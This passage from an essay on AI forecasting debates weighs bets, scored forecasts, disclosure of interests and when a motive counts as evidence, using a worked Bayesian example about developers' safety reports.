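Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky couldn't collect his winnings after the end of the world. This makes the bet work like a loan. Doubling $100 over 13 years equals about 5.5% annual interest above inflation, so someone who simply needed cash might accept these terms without fearing AI.

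The second bet was only an offer, and turning it down would prove little. Someone who believes in a 25% chance would expect to break even (0.25 × $3,000 = 0.75 × $1,000 = $750), so they would have no financial reason to accept. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as AGI. Brundage's bet is more informative. He should expect to lose money unless he thinks success is at least 91% likely ($20,000 ÷ $22,000), and the tasks include scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. But he may have accepted poor odds to draw attention to the question.

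Scored forecasts take less effort and cover more questions. The superforecasters learned from their score how badly they had misjudged the Mathematical Olympiad, which they would not have learned from introspection. Scores could also help explain sudden changes of mood. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, belief in short timelines spread quickly through the AI world after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024. Opinion swung back in the second half of 2025, and in early 2026 many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. It argues that AI was getting a bit more useful every month throughout this period. If so, some of these people were probably reacting to each other, and dated forecasts would show which of them had better reasons.

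People can also be selective about which failed predictions they count. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* lists predictions that turned out wrong, including Hinton's about radiologists and Amodei's about code. That is fair, but to judge whether sceptics forecast any better, readers also need a list of sceptics' mistakes, such as LeCun's about "GPT-5000".

Disclosing interests is the easiest check to introduce and probably the weakest. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers estimate the value of a jar of coins they could see only from a distance. Advisers who had seen it up close gave them suggestions, and some advisers earned more if the volunteers guessed too high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough. A funding statement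 in an AI report is still better than none, but it gives readers little idea of how much to discount the report's claims.

### When a motive counts as evidence

In the 1940s C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for a common way of avoiding an argument by assuming that your opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be so silly. "Doomers want a religion" and "sceptics are paid by the industry" are both examples, and both let the speaker avoid discussing whether AI could escape human control. Opponents can always make the same kind of accusation in return, because everyone in this debate has something to gain. One reader who argued about Taylor's post noted that even universities and think tanks benefit from saying that a technology is full of both promise and danger, since people then need their advice.

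Readers can fairly treat a motive, like a belief's origin, as evidence when they can't check a claim themselves. For example, they usually can't tell which results a company decided not to publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of the downsides. If that is accurate, readers should give less weight to good news from OpenAI, even when all of it is true.

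A developer's reassuring safety report is weaker evidence the more likely the developer would be to publish one about an unsafe model. Suppose you think a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that its developer would publish a reassuring report 90% of the time if the model were safe. If an honest developer would publish such a report about an unsafe model 20% of the time, the report should raise your confidence that the model is safe to 82% (0.9 ÷ 1.1). If a self-interested developer would do so 70% of the time, your confidence should rise only to 56% (0.9 ÷ 1.6). The second report is very weak evidence that the model is safe, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

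Motives matter most when the dispute is about whom to trust with power. Critics are right to ask whether Anthropic's leaders want to keep humans in control, because the answer matters a great deal to whether those leaders should be the ones to build a superintelligence, even though it has no bearing on how hard alignment is.
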